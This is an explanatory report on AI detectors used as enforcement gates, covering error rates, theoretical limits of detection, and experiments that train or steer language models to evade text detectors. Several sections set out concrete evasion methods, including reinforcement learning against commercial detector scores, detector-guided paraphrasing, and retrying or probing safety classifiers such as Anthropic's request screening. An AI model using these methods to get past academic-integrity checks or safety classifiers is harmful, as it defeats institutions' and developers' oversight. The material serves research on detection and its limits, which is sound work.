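# Enforcement by AI detectors when generators are optimized to evade them

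## How a detector becomes a gate, and what its errors mean

AI detectors are programs that score an item for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden class. The best-known ones look for text written by a language model, and schools adopted them soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Others look for requests that could help someone make a weapon, or for signs that an AI agent is misbehaving. A score has no effect until an institution adds a gate, which is a rule that acts on the score, such as grading only essays that score below a threshold. The generator is the model or person whose output the detector scores, and an evader is a generator, or someone using one, that changes the output so that the detector will pass it.

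Many universities run student essays through Turnitin, a company whose software already checked essays for plagiarism. Its AI report gives the percentage of an essay's prose that the software classifies as AI-generated. Turnitin's guide for instructors, *Using the AI Writing Report*, warns that this number "should not be used as the sole basis" for acting against a student. The company also hides any score from 1 to 19% because its own tests produced more false alarms in that range.

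Publishers screen manuscripts in much the same way. For its 2026 track of position papers (papers that argue for a view), the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) required people to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing. The track's chairs then ran the nearly one thousand submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector.

An AI company screens requests before its model answers. Anthropic runs small automated classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5. When one flags a biology question, the question goes to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains.

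These gates differ in who makes the decision. Anthropic's acts automatically and immediately, and a user flagged by mistake gets a worse answer but loses little else. Turnitin's is officially only a flag that sends the essay to a person for review. NeurIPS used both approaches. The chairs rejected 77 papers on the score alone, with no ordinary right of appeal, and another 101 on a somewhat lower score plus something else, such as an author's statement that no AI was involved. For another 123, they asked authors to prove their innocence with a version history.

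Flagging work for human review is a weaker protection than it sounds if the reviewer has no other evidence. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, cite a college that investigates any paper scoring 25% or more on Turnitin's indicator. They argue that staff who already know the score look for tidy punctuation and stock phrases, find them because many people write that way, and count them as confirmation. If they are right, the review adds very little evidence beyond the score.

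### Two families of text detector

Detectors in the first family measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, given the words so far. A detector can run a finished text through such a model and look up the probability of each word that actually came. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(word *i* | the words before it) )

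A text has a perplexity of 20 if each word had about a one in twenty chance of coming next. Machine text tends to score low because a model mostly picks words it rates as likely. But plain or formulaic human prose scores low too.

Later methods try to get around this. DetectGPT (2023) makes many small changes to a passage and measures how its probability changes. As *Sem-Detect* (2026) summarizes the idea, these edits tend to lower the probability of a model's own text but have no such regular effect on human text. Binoculars (2024) scores the text against two related language models and uses the contrast between them, which helps with passages that are unusual because of their subject.

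None of these methods has to be trained on AI texts, but each needs a reference model that predicts words roughly as the generator does. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) tested several detectors with different reference models. Using the oldest, GPT-2 Medium, clearly changed how much AI text Binoculars and a faster version of DetectGPT caught. The researchers took this as some evidence that such detectors need new reference models as generators advance.

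The second family of detectors learns from examples. A developer trains a classifier on labeled texts by people and by AI, often starting from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The strength of this approach is that nobody has to specify in advance how the two kinds of text differ, but the classifier may learn quirks of one particular generator or collection. *Decoding the AI Pen* (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024) describes work in which detectors trained on one model's text did worse on another's. Some tools combine both families' methods. Ghostbuster, for instance, trains a simple classifier on features from weaker language models, according to *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026).

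Watermarking is a separate approach in which a model's owner plants a hidden statistical pattern in its output and later tests for it. It works only if the owner cooperates, and an evader can choose a model without a watermark.

Only the second family has a counterpart outside text authorship. A dangerous question can be worded as predictably as a harmless one, so perplexity doesn't help screen requests. Anthropic instead wrote rules for what its biology classifier should and should not catch, then trained the classifier on data built from those rules.

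### Thresholds and error rates

Either kind of detector produces a number, and somebody then has to choose the threshold, the score above which the gate flags an item. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set this out formally. With *s* for the score and *τ* for the threshold:

false positive rate = Pr[ *s* ≥ *τ* | the item is innocent ]

detection rate = Pr[ *s* ≥ *τ* | the item is forbidden ]

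Raising the threshold lowers both. Fewer innocent people get into trouble and more offenders get through, and no setting of *τ* escapes the trade.

A detector score of 0.5 usually does not mean there is an even chance that a machine wrote the text. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates for several free detectors on RAID, a large public test set. GLTR, an early tool of the first family, flagged 99.3% of the human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. Binoculars flagged none at 0.5. It is therefore sensible to decide first how many false accusations are tolerable, and then to find the threshold that keeps the detector under that limit, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap.

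The NeurIPS chairs found that such caution also makes machine-written papers harder to catch. Pangram cuts a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, flags each window that it rates above 0.75, and reports the share of windows flagged. The chairs worried that one AI-polished sentence could get a whole window flagged, so they tried smaller windows on ten papers that they had ChatGPT write. With the normal windows, all ten scored 100%. With windows of about 100 words, seven of the ten reached 90%, and with 50-word windows none did. The chairs chose 100 words, which cut the share of real submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. The ten-paper test suggests that about three in ten wholly machine-written papers would also score below 90%, the threshold for rejection on score alone.

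Vendors often quote accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. It is a poor guide to a gate because it depends on the mix of items. If one essay in ten is AI-written, a detector that passes everything is 90% accurate. Even with equal numbers of each, accuracy can hide whether any single verdict is reliable enough to act on. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) illustrates this with two hypothetical detectors. One identifies 1% of AI texts with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. The other is right 50.5% of the time on everything. Their accuracy is identical, but a school could act on the first detector's certain cases and on none of the second's verdicts.

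Researchers more often report AUROC, the chance that a random forbidden item scores higher than a random innocent one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the mix of forbidden and innocent items, or on any one threshold, but it averages over thresholds that no school would use. Suppose 2% of human essays score above every AI essay, and the other 98% score below every AI essay. AUROC is 0.98, but a gate that allows 1% false positives must set its threshold above every AI essay, so it catches none of them. Suppose instead that 2% of AI essays score below every human essay and the rest score above them all. AUROC is again 0.98, but the gate can catch 98% of AI essays with no false positives.

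Real detectors show a milder version of this. Tufts and colleagues tested seven on unfamiliar kinds of text. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.85 and LogRank, a simpler statistical method, had 0.78, but at a 1% false positive rate Binoculars caught 58% of the AI text and LogRank caught 9%. On one task, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught under 20%. A gate that can punish people should therefore be judged by its detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

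Even that figure depends on both the detector and the kind of text. With false positives held at 1%, Perrone and Romano (2026) found in *ARB* that Binoculars caught 93.5% of text straight from a model, 83% after the same model had rewritten its own text, and 15% when a model had rewritten a person's draft. Whether it should catch a rewritten draft of that last kind depends on what the institution forbids, and many school rules are vague on this. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from a British think tank on higher education, concludes that there is no universal false positive rate either, because the rate varies with the tool, the sample and the settings.

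### Ten thousand essays

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. Its detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. (Some commercial products have done better in audits, and many tools have done much worse.) The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 9% of the 990 flagged essays are by innocent students.

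Now suppose some of the students who use AI learn to evade the detector. The detector, its threshold and the honest students' writing haven't changed, so there are still 90 false flags, but fewer true ones.

| Detection rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 45% | 450 | 90 | 17% |
| 9% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 20 | 90 | 82% |

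In the last row, four out of five flags are wrong, although the false positive rate is unchanged. An honest student who was flagged could once expect a panel to treat the flag as near-proof, and would have suffered for it. That student now has a strong statistical defence, but the panel may not know this, because nothing in the detector's output has changed.

Before any flag, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the multiplier is 90 and the odds become 10 to 1. If the detection rate drops to 2%, the multiplier is 2 and the odds become 2 to 9. If it drops to 1%, the same as the false positive rate, a flag leaves the odds unchanged.

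Accuracy barely reflects any of this. It drops from 98.1% in the first row to 89.3% in the last, slightly below the 90% that a detector would score by flagging nobody.

Evasion has to be common before it does this much harm. If evaders always get through and the detector still catches 90% of everyone else's AI essays, detection falls to the level in the second row only when half of the AI users evade, to the third when nine in ten do, and to the last when nearly all do. A low false positive rate also protects innocent students. At 0.1%, the university would flag 9 of them instead of 90, and even if detection fell to 2%, 31% of flagged students would be innocent.

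Bassett and colleagues hold the false positive rate at 1% and the detection rate at 90%, and vary how many papers are AI-written. Out of 1,000 papers, a flag is right 97.5% of the time if 300 are AI-written, 90.9% if 100 are, and 47.6% if only 10 are. Because a university never knows the true number, Bassett and colleagues conclude that a score cannot show guilt to be more likely than not. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that instructors avoid detectors, relies on the same argument.

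As it stands, the argument seems too quick. A university doesn't need to know exactly what share of papers involve AI, and few would guess that it is only one in a hundred. If it is 10% or more, a flag from this imaginary detector is right at least nine times in ten. The bigger problem is the second unknown, the detection rate. A university can at least estimate its false positive rate by running the detector on essays from before ChatGPT, though Bassett and colleagues doubt that old essays resemble what students write today. It has no comparable way to learn what share of this year's AI essays got through, because it didn't notice the ones that did.

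### What an evader may have to work with

How far the detection rate falls depends partly on what the evader knows about the detector. Anyone can download Binoculars and study it. Vendors keep the workings of commercial detectors private, but NeurIPS has published the product and version it used, the window size and the cut-offs for rejection, so future authors know roughly what to aim for.

Seeing the detector's score after each attempt also helps an evader, who can then change one word at a time and keep the changes that lower the score. Tufts and colleagues report earlier work in which word swaps chosen this way cut DetectGPT's detection rate below 5%, even at a threshold that flagged 40% of human text. A yes-or-no result gives the evader much less information. Students see Turnitin's report only if the instructor allows it, and a Claude user learns only that the model switched.

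The number of queries and the price of each also matter. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

The last factor is whether an evader can try again. Anthropic's users can edit a blocked message and resend it. If a detector caught 90% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an evader would have a 90% chance of getting at least one through in 22 tries. The true odds are probably worse for the evader, because real attempts at the same request resemble each other. A student or an author usually submits once, but either may first test the text on a detector that anyone can buy access to, in which case being limited to one submission is not much of a restriction.

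Evaders don't need to query a detector or see its scores themselves. The maker of a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors take it for human writing, can spend months querying detectors and sell the result to students who never see a score. Access to queries and scores differs from gate to gate, and it affects how much an experiment proves about a particular gate. An attack developed with a million scored queries to an open detector threatens a university's gate only if it also works on a detector the attacker never queried.

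## Mathematical arguments about the limits of detection

If AI text were statistically identical to human text, no detector could work. When the two are similar but not identical, a formula relates the performance of the best possible detector to a single number, the total variation distance between them. Researchers agree on the formula but disagree about how large the distance is and how much an evader can shrink it.

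### The total variation bound

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers two probability distributions over all possible essays. One gives the probability that a person writes each essay, and the other gives the probability that an AI does. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to the same set of essays. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no essay can come from both.

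A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set of essays, namely those it flags. Its detection rate is the probability of that set in the AI lottery, and its false positive rate is the probability of the same set in the human lottery. No set has a larger difference than TV, so for every detector:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is also the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1 at a false positive rate of 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under it is:

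AUROC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

To catch 90% of AI essays at a 1% false positive rate, a school therefore needs a distance of at least 0.89. The inequality holds for any two sources, not only sources of text, but an evader may be unable to make a harmful request look exactly like a harmless one and still get what they want.

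Even the best possible detector often falls short of these limits. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector does reach the bound if it flags every text that is more probable in AI writing than in human writing. But that rule determines the false positive rate, which may be far above what a school would accept. Suppose a detector checks a single sentence for one feature, which appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, so the bound allows 11% detection at a 1% false positive rate. To stay at 1%, the detector can flag only one in fifty of the sentences that have the feature, which catches 1.2% of AI sentences. Its AUROC is 0.55, also below the limit of 0.595.

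### How large the distance is

Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly measure the distance between human and machine text, because there are far too many possible essays. They argue that detection will keep getting harder, on the assumption that more advanced models come closer to human text. They support this assumption with two experiments. In one, larger neural networks more closely matched an artificial language whose texts were three tokens long (tokens are the words or word pieces that a model reads and writes). In the other, the researchers sorted real tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and compared the label sequences of human text with those of text from four sizes of GPT-2. The larger models' sequences were again closer to the human ones.

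This is weak evidence about current models. Sorting tokens into five groups discards most of the information that could distinguish two texts and can only shrink the measured distance, so the true distance might have stayed large while the measured one fell. GPT-2 is also a base model, trained only to continue text, and later experiments suggest that text from base models looks more human to detectors than text from the assistants built from them.

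Working detectors give better evidence about TV, but they can only show a minimum for it. The bound implies that TV is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In Perrone and Romano's test, Binoculars caught 93.5% of text straight from a model at a 1% false positive rate, so TV there is at least 0.925. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that detectors exceed 99% accuracy on texts that resemble their training data. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, an accuracy of *a* implies a TV of at least 2*a* − 1, as Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, so TV in this case is at least 0.98. The bound therefore hardly limits the detection of AI text that nobody has tried to disguise.

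A detector's failure proves much less than its success. Binoculars caught 15% of human drafts that a model had rewritten, which implies only that the distance was at least 0.14. It could have been 0.14 or 0.9, since a better detector might have caught far more. An attack that beats every existing detector therefore doesn't show that detection is impossible.

### More text from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound but think it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine many samples from the same source, such as posts from a social media account that may be a bot. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between a collection of AI posts and an equally large collection of human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless the two sources are identical. The number of posts needed for detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the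 total variation distance between the two sources for a single post.

If a feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences, a detector can count how often it occurs. In 100 independent sentences, human counts cluster around 50 and AI counts around 60, and AUROC rises from 0.55 for a single sentence to about 0.92. With 400 sentences it is about 0.998. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches 1.2% of single AI sentences, about 37% of 100-sentence AI samples and about 96% of 400-sentence AI samples. If the gap were five percentage points instead of ten, the detector would need about four times as many sentences to do as well.

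Their experiments with real text show the same pattern. On news and Wikipedia passages, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. The AUROC of their own simple classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so the classifier probably also benefited from something else.

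Schnell points out that the two results don't conflict. One concerns what happens when the distance shrinks, and the other concerns how more evidence can improve detection at whatever distance remains. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. A social network may have thousands of posts from an account, while a university often has to judge a single essay.

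An essay's many sentences aren't independent, because they share an author and a subject. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences and find that a detector needs more of them than it would if they were independent. How many more depends on how strong the dependence is and how many sentences it links. The researchers conclude that detection remains possible at any distance above zero, but this holds only if the groups of dependent sentences stay small as the text grows.

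*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) models text as a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. Under its assumptions, the influence of the starting point fades exponentially, so distant parts of a text are nearly independent and length helps a great deal. But a writer's habits persist throughout a text, which limits how much length helps. Suppose people's rates of using the feature from the example average 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the rates in AI texts vary just as much around 60%. AUROC is then about 0.74 with 100 sentences and 0.75 with 400. It can't exceed 0.76 however long the text is, because even if the author's rate were known exactly, a rate of 57% could belong to a person or a machine. Real detectors use many features at once, which raises this limit.

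### Writers who resemble the machine

Schnell objects to treating all human writing as drawn from a single probability distribution, since a novelist and a schoolchild write differently. Garland works out what this means for a university that doesn't know how each student writes.

In an extreme case, a model writes exactly like one student in ten and nothing like the rest. The distance between its text and the student body's is 0.9, so the bound allows 91% detection at a 1% false positive rate. The best possible detector catches only 10%. It can't separate the model from the students who write like it, so to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, it can flag only one in ten texts in that style, and every false accusation falls on those students. If the university promises each student a false positive rate of at most 1%, detection drops to 1%.

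Garland's general result is that if a university promises every student a maximum false accusation rate, the detection rate can't exceed that maximum plus the distance between AI text and the most similar student's writing. If the maximum is 1% and the distance is 0.05, a detector catches at most 6% of AI essays. A university that limits only the average rate can catch more, but only by making more false accusations. If 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI essays, it must flag at least 7.5% of honest essays on average.

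These figures are illustrations, and Garland says nobody has measured the real ones. The argument that they are plausible relies partly on a 2023 test in which detectors flagged 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. But poor results from particular detectors don't show that the distance is small. As a counterexample, Schnell cites detectors that Jiang and colleagues built for Graduate Record Examination essays. These separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers, so few of those writers can have had a style very close to ChatGPT's unaltered one.

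Schnell and Garland both recommend gathering other evidence. A finished essay is fixed, but an examiner can question its author and base each question on the previous answer. The same bound applies to this conversation, but the examiner can choose questions that students who wrote their own essays are likely to answer differently from students who used a generator. Drafts and earlier work by the same student can help for a similar reason.

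### The gate as a game

An evader can change how often the feature appears in AI text. In the running example, removing it from a random one in six of the AI sentences that have it alters about ten sentences in every hundred and lowers the AI rate from 60% to 50%, the same as the human rate. The feature then no longer helps a detector distinguish AI text from human text, even with a sample of a million sentences.

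*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) analyzes this kind of contest, with problems such as image forensics and spam in mind. The attacker can alter the items in a sequence, but the average change per item is limited. If a feature has rate *p* in one source and *q* in the other, the attacker wins once the limit reaches |*p* − *q*|, however long the sequence. For more complicated sources, the limit must reach the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average change per item that turns one distribution into the other.

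The evader has to choose carefully which sentences to change. If it changed one in ten at random, removing the feature where it was present and adding it where it was absent, the AI rate would fall only to 58%, and a detector would still identify a long text as AI-written.

Barni and Tondi assume independent items and a detector that looks only at how often each kind occurs. Real prose has many features, some unknown to the evader, and a rewrite that removes one may introduce another. The evader also needs the essay to keep its meaning and earn a decent grade. The relevant quantity for a gate is therefore the smallest distance an evader can reach with text that meets these requirements. Adding that distance to the false positive rate gives an upper limit on the detection ceiling, the best combination of error rates that any detector could reach against a generator that adapts to it. None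 of these theories gives a value for this distance for student essays.

Making machine text only partly human-like still makes it harder to detect. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives bounds for this case. If half of the text is human-like, the term that measures the benefit of length shrinks to a quarter of its size, so a detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) describes a paraphraser that imitates particular people's styles. It evaded every detector tested on single documents, but the human and machine texts became distinguishable again with more documents. Such a tool could protect a student who submits one essay much better than it could protect an account with thousands of posts.

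The outcome also depends on who chooses first. Suppose a detector can check only one of two features, and an evader has time to fix only one. An evader who knows which feature will be checked fixes that one and always gets through. If the detector's operator instead picks the feature after learning which one the evader fixed, the detector always catches the text. If both choose at random without knowing the other's choice, the detector catches half of the texts.

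Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is never worse than moving first. It is strictly better unless the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. They argue that the side that adapts faster is the one that moves second. A spam filter that retrains every few hours can respond to spammers who change their emails once a week, but if the filter stays the same for months, spammers can study it.

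Most schools adopt a detector first, and students can then learn to evade it. A publisher could recheck its archive with next year's detector, which would force authors to fool software that doesn't exist yet. For an AI company, rechecking comes too late once it has answered a dangerous question. *Hitting a Moving Target* proposes a detector that adjusts its boundary using the submitted texts, so that it responds after the evader has acted. This can bring a detector closer to the total variation bound but not above it, because the bound already assumes a detector that responds perfectly to the evader's final output.

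An evader who can see the detector's scores regains the advantage. In the two-feature game, a few scored attempts would reveal which feature the detector checks, and its catch rate would fall from half to zero. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) raises the possibility that an evader could train a model to minimize a known detection score. In *Beating the Style Detector* (2026), an AI agent that saw its scores got two of five texts past a detector within twenty rounds. However, a lower score on one detector doesn't necessarily mean a smaller distance from human writing, because the evader may only have found that detector's blind spots.

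## Experiments in which the generator is optimized against the detector

An evader can use a detector's scores to train a generator. In the usual setup, a language model writes several versions of a text, and the detector gives each one a probability of being AI-written. Versions that the detector rates as human earn a higher score, called the reward, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write like them. After enough rounds, the model can write this way without the detector.

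A model that pursued the detector's score alone could end up writing nonsense that the detector happens to pass. Researchers therefore add terms that hold it back. In simplified form, training maximizes:

(1 − detector's AI probability) + *a* × similarity of meaning − *b* × drift from the original model

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. Researchers choose the weights *a* and *b*, and some set *a* to zero. When both weights are small, the model tends to evade the detector better but write worse text.

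### The early demonstration

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had Meta's base model Llama-2-7B write pairs of continuations for snippets of web pages. A detector scored both, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the one scored as more human. Less than a day of training lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector from 0.84 to 0.63. The model stayed nearly as good at predicting human text, with perplexity rising from 8.7 to 9.0. When the researchers reduced the penalty for drifting from the original model, AUROC fell to 0.28.

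An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank AI text as more human than human text. That makes it very bad at screening out AI text, but anyone who knew the ranking had flipped could reverse the detector's verdicts and do better than guessing.

The researchers also checked whether evasion learned against one detector transferred to others. A simple detector based on average word probability was easy to beat. Training against it lowered its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32, but lowered the median across six open detectors only from 0.80 to 0.74. RoBERTa-large was harder to beat, and training against it brought the median down to 0.65. Nicks and colleagues conclude that strong detectors rely on features that other good detectors also use, so beating one helps against the rest. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases, and DetectGPT is a clear exception, since it was fairly easy to beat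 but training against it gave the best transfer of all.

Evasion transferred less consistently to commercial detectors. Training against the open RoBERTa-large detector cut Originality.ai's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, although the training did not use Originality's scores. This is probably because Originality also uses a RoBERTa-like model. The same training slightly reduced Winston AI's performance but did not reduce GPTZero's or Sapling's.

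The most relevant test for schools measured how well Originality, the strongest of the four products, detected AI-generated creative writing. At a 1% false positive rate, Originality caught 89% of stories from a small chat model. After the model was trained for one round against Originality's scores, Originality caught 32% of its stories, and after a second round it caught 23%. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, a drop to 23% would raise the share of flagged essays that came from innocent students from 9% to about 28%, if every student who used AI had such a model. Fewer than 10,000 detector queries were enough for useful training, and for the commercial products that many queries usually cost under $150.

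Nicks and colleagues argue from these results that schools should stop using detectors, and that robust detection may be unsolvable in practice. But their experiments kept every detector fixed, so they measure what an evader gains before the detector's developer responds.

### Commercial scores as the reward

In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) trained six copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite AI text, each against a different detector. Four of the detectors were commercial. The reward included a small penalty for drift but no term for preserving meaning. They then tested all six models against all six detectors on 300 news summaries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 had reworded.

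Before further rewriting, GPTZero passed 4% of these summaries and Originality passed none. After the model trained against Originality had rewritten them, Originality passed 94%, GPTZero passed 84%, and Winston and Sapling passed all of them. The model trained against an open detector from OpenAI did far worse, getting 2% past GPTZero and none past Originality. Training against a strong commercial detector therefore seems to work much better for evasion than training against a weak open one.

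The Originality-trained model's average pass rate across all six detectors was 95%, but this overstates the effect of its rewriting, because OpenAI's detector had passed every summary before the rewriting and another open detector had passed half. Pass rates also depend on the threshold. After the rewriting, AUROC was still 0.84 for GPTZero and 0.80 for Originality, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the rewrites but also led to more false accusations.

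Feedback from Originality greatly helped the model evade Originality but hardly helped it evade GPTZero. David and Gervais trained another copy of the model on the same texts in the ordinary way, without a detector. Only 18% of its summaries got past Originality, compared with 94% for the model trained with feedback. But 82% got past GPTZero, almost as many as for the model trained with feedback.

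An evader can also skip training. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had an ordinary model rewrite a text, choosing each next word by which candidate a detector scored as most human. With OpenAI's RoBERTa-large as the guiding detector, the detection rate at 1% false positives fell by an average of 88% across eight detectors, two of which looked for watermarks. For example, the rate fell from 32.3% to 0.3% for Fast-DetectGPT (the faster version of DetectGPT) and from 76.8% to 14.2% for the MAGE classifier.

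Paraphrasing without a detector's guidance cut detection by an average of only 30%, and it sometimes made text easier to detect, raising Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.87. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) similarly reports that light rewriting by a small model added that model's own patterns to ChatGPT's text and made it easier to detect.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that their method transfers so widely because all good detectors converge on the same picture of human writing. *AuthorMist* counts against this as a general explanation, because its training against OpenAI's detector didn't help against GPTZero or Originality.

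### Training against two detectors at once

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to evade RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT together. The reward also covered preserving meaning, but with a tenth of the weight given to evasion. They tested the trained model on 15,310 human and 14,656 AI texts from MAGE, a public collection. The model rewrote each AI text once, without querying any detector.

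| Detector | Used in training | AUROC, before and after | Caught at 1% false positives: unaltered | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 0.806, 0.691 | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 0.661, 0.089 | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 0.705, 0.055 | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE classifier | No | 0.983, 0.891 | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
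| Mean | | 0.789, 0.432 | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The main limit is the choice of detectors. All four are open research tools, and three of them caught fewer than 40% of the unaltered AI texts. The RoBERTa detector was trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Binoculars used two versions of GPT-2 as its reference models, and its results depend on how old those models are. The MAGE classifier is the only strong detector of the four, so the fall in its detection rate from 84.3% to 8.9% is the most informative result. Its AUROC was still 0.89, and at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have caught 27% of the rewrites.

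Binoculars' AUROC of 0.055 means that it usually rated StealthRL's rewrites as less machine-like than human writing. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.945. By the total variation bound, that is possible only if the distance between the rewrites and human writing is at least 0.67, so the rewrites remained distinguishable from human text. A detector that also flagged extremely "human" scores might catch many of them, at least until an evader trained against that detector too.

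Other researchers' tests of StealthRL support this reading. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran it against RADAR, a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing. At its standard threshold, RADAR flagged 72% of the unaltered AI texts and 99% of StealthRL's rewrites, so rewriting made detection more likely.

Wang and colleagues found that the success of their own method, DEPO, also depended on which detector it was trained against. A version trained against the MAGE classifier got 86% of one set of texts past that classifier and 65% past RADAR. A version trained against RADAR got 95% past RADAR and 19% past the MAGE classifier. The two versions were also trained on different collections of text, so the choice of detector may not explain all of the difference.

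### Base models pass without any optimization

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, gave the first sentences of 256 human-written passages to two versions of Llama-3-8B, the base model and the one Meta further trained as an assistant, and had each continue the passages. They did not optimize against any detector.

| Continuations by Llama-3-8B | GPTZero's average human probability | Pangram's average human probability |
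|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Assistant version | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar with opening sentences from AI-written passages, and with another model, Qwen3-8B.

Both versions are machines and share most of their training, so the two detectors seem to respond largely to habits that a model picks up when a company turns it into an assistant. After some more training on ordinary web pages, the assistant version's continuations regained much of their human appearance, which supports this explanation.

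There is a theoretical reason to expect this, since a base model is trained to match the distribution of mostly human text. But the result doesn't show that base-model text is undetectable. Vendors have good reason to train their detectors mainly on assistants' output, because that is what students submit, and a detector may do badly on text it has rarely seen. In the earlier work by Nicks and colleagues, GPTZero and Winston were close to guessing on unaltered text from base Llama-2, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.53, but Originality scored 0.99. So at least one commercial product could recognize text from that base model, although the model was an older one.

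A base model doesn't follow instructions, so a student can't ask it for an essay. Xu and colleagues turned it into a rewriting tool with as little training as possible. They had GPT-5-nano paraphrase 11,757 human passages, then trained the base model to turn each paraphrase back into the human original. They applied the tool to 256 AI-written passages for ten rounds, each time rewriting the previous round's output. GPT-5-nano scored how much of the original meaning survived, from 0 to 10.

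On average, both detectors' human probabilities rose over the rounds while the meaning score gradually fell. Five passages that the researchers print in full, rewritten with Llama-3-8B, give an idea of the pace:

| Passage | Meaning score after rounds 1, 2 and 10 | GPTZero, human probability | Pangram, human probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| News item on a police apology | 8, 9, 9 | 8%, 21%, 100% | 0%, 100%, 100% |
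| News item on amputee football | 10, 10, 9 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 100%, 100% |
| Mathematics abstract | 10, 9, 8 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Summary of a novel | 9, 9, 6 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| News item on a Google product | 9, 9, 7 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

Two rounds cost little meaning but often left at least one detector unconvinced. After ten rounds only the mathematics abstract was still caught, and only by Pangram. (GPTZero had already rated the football item as human before any rewriting.)

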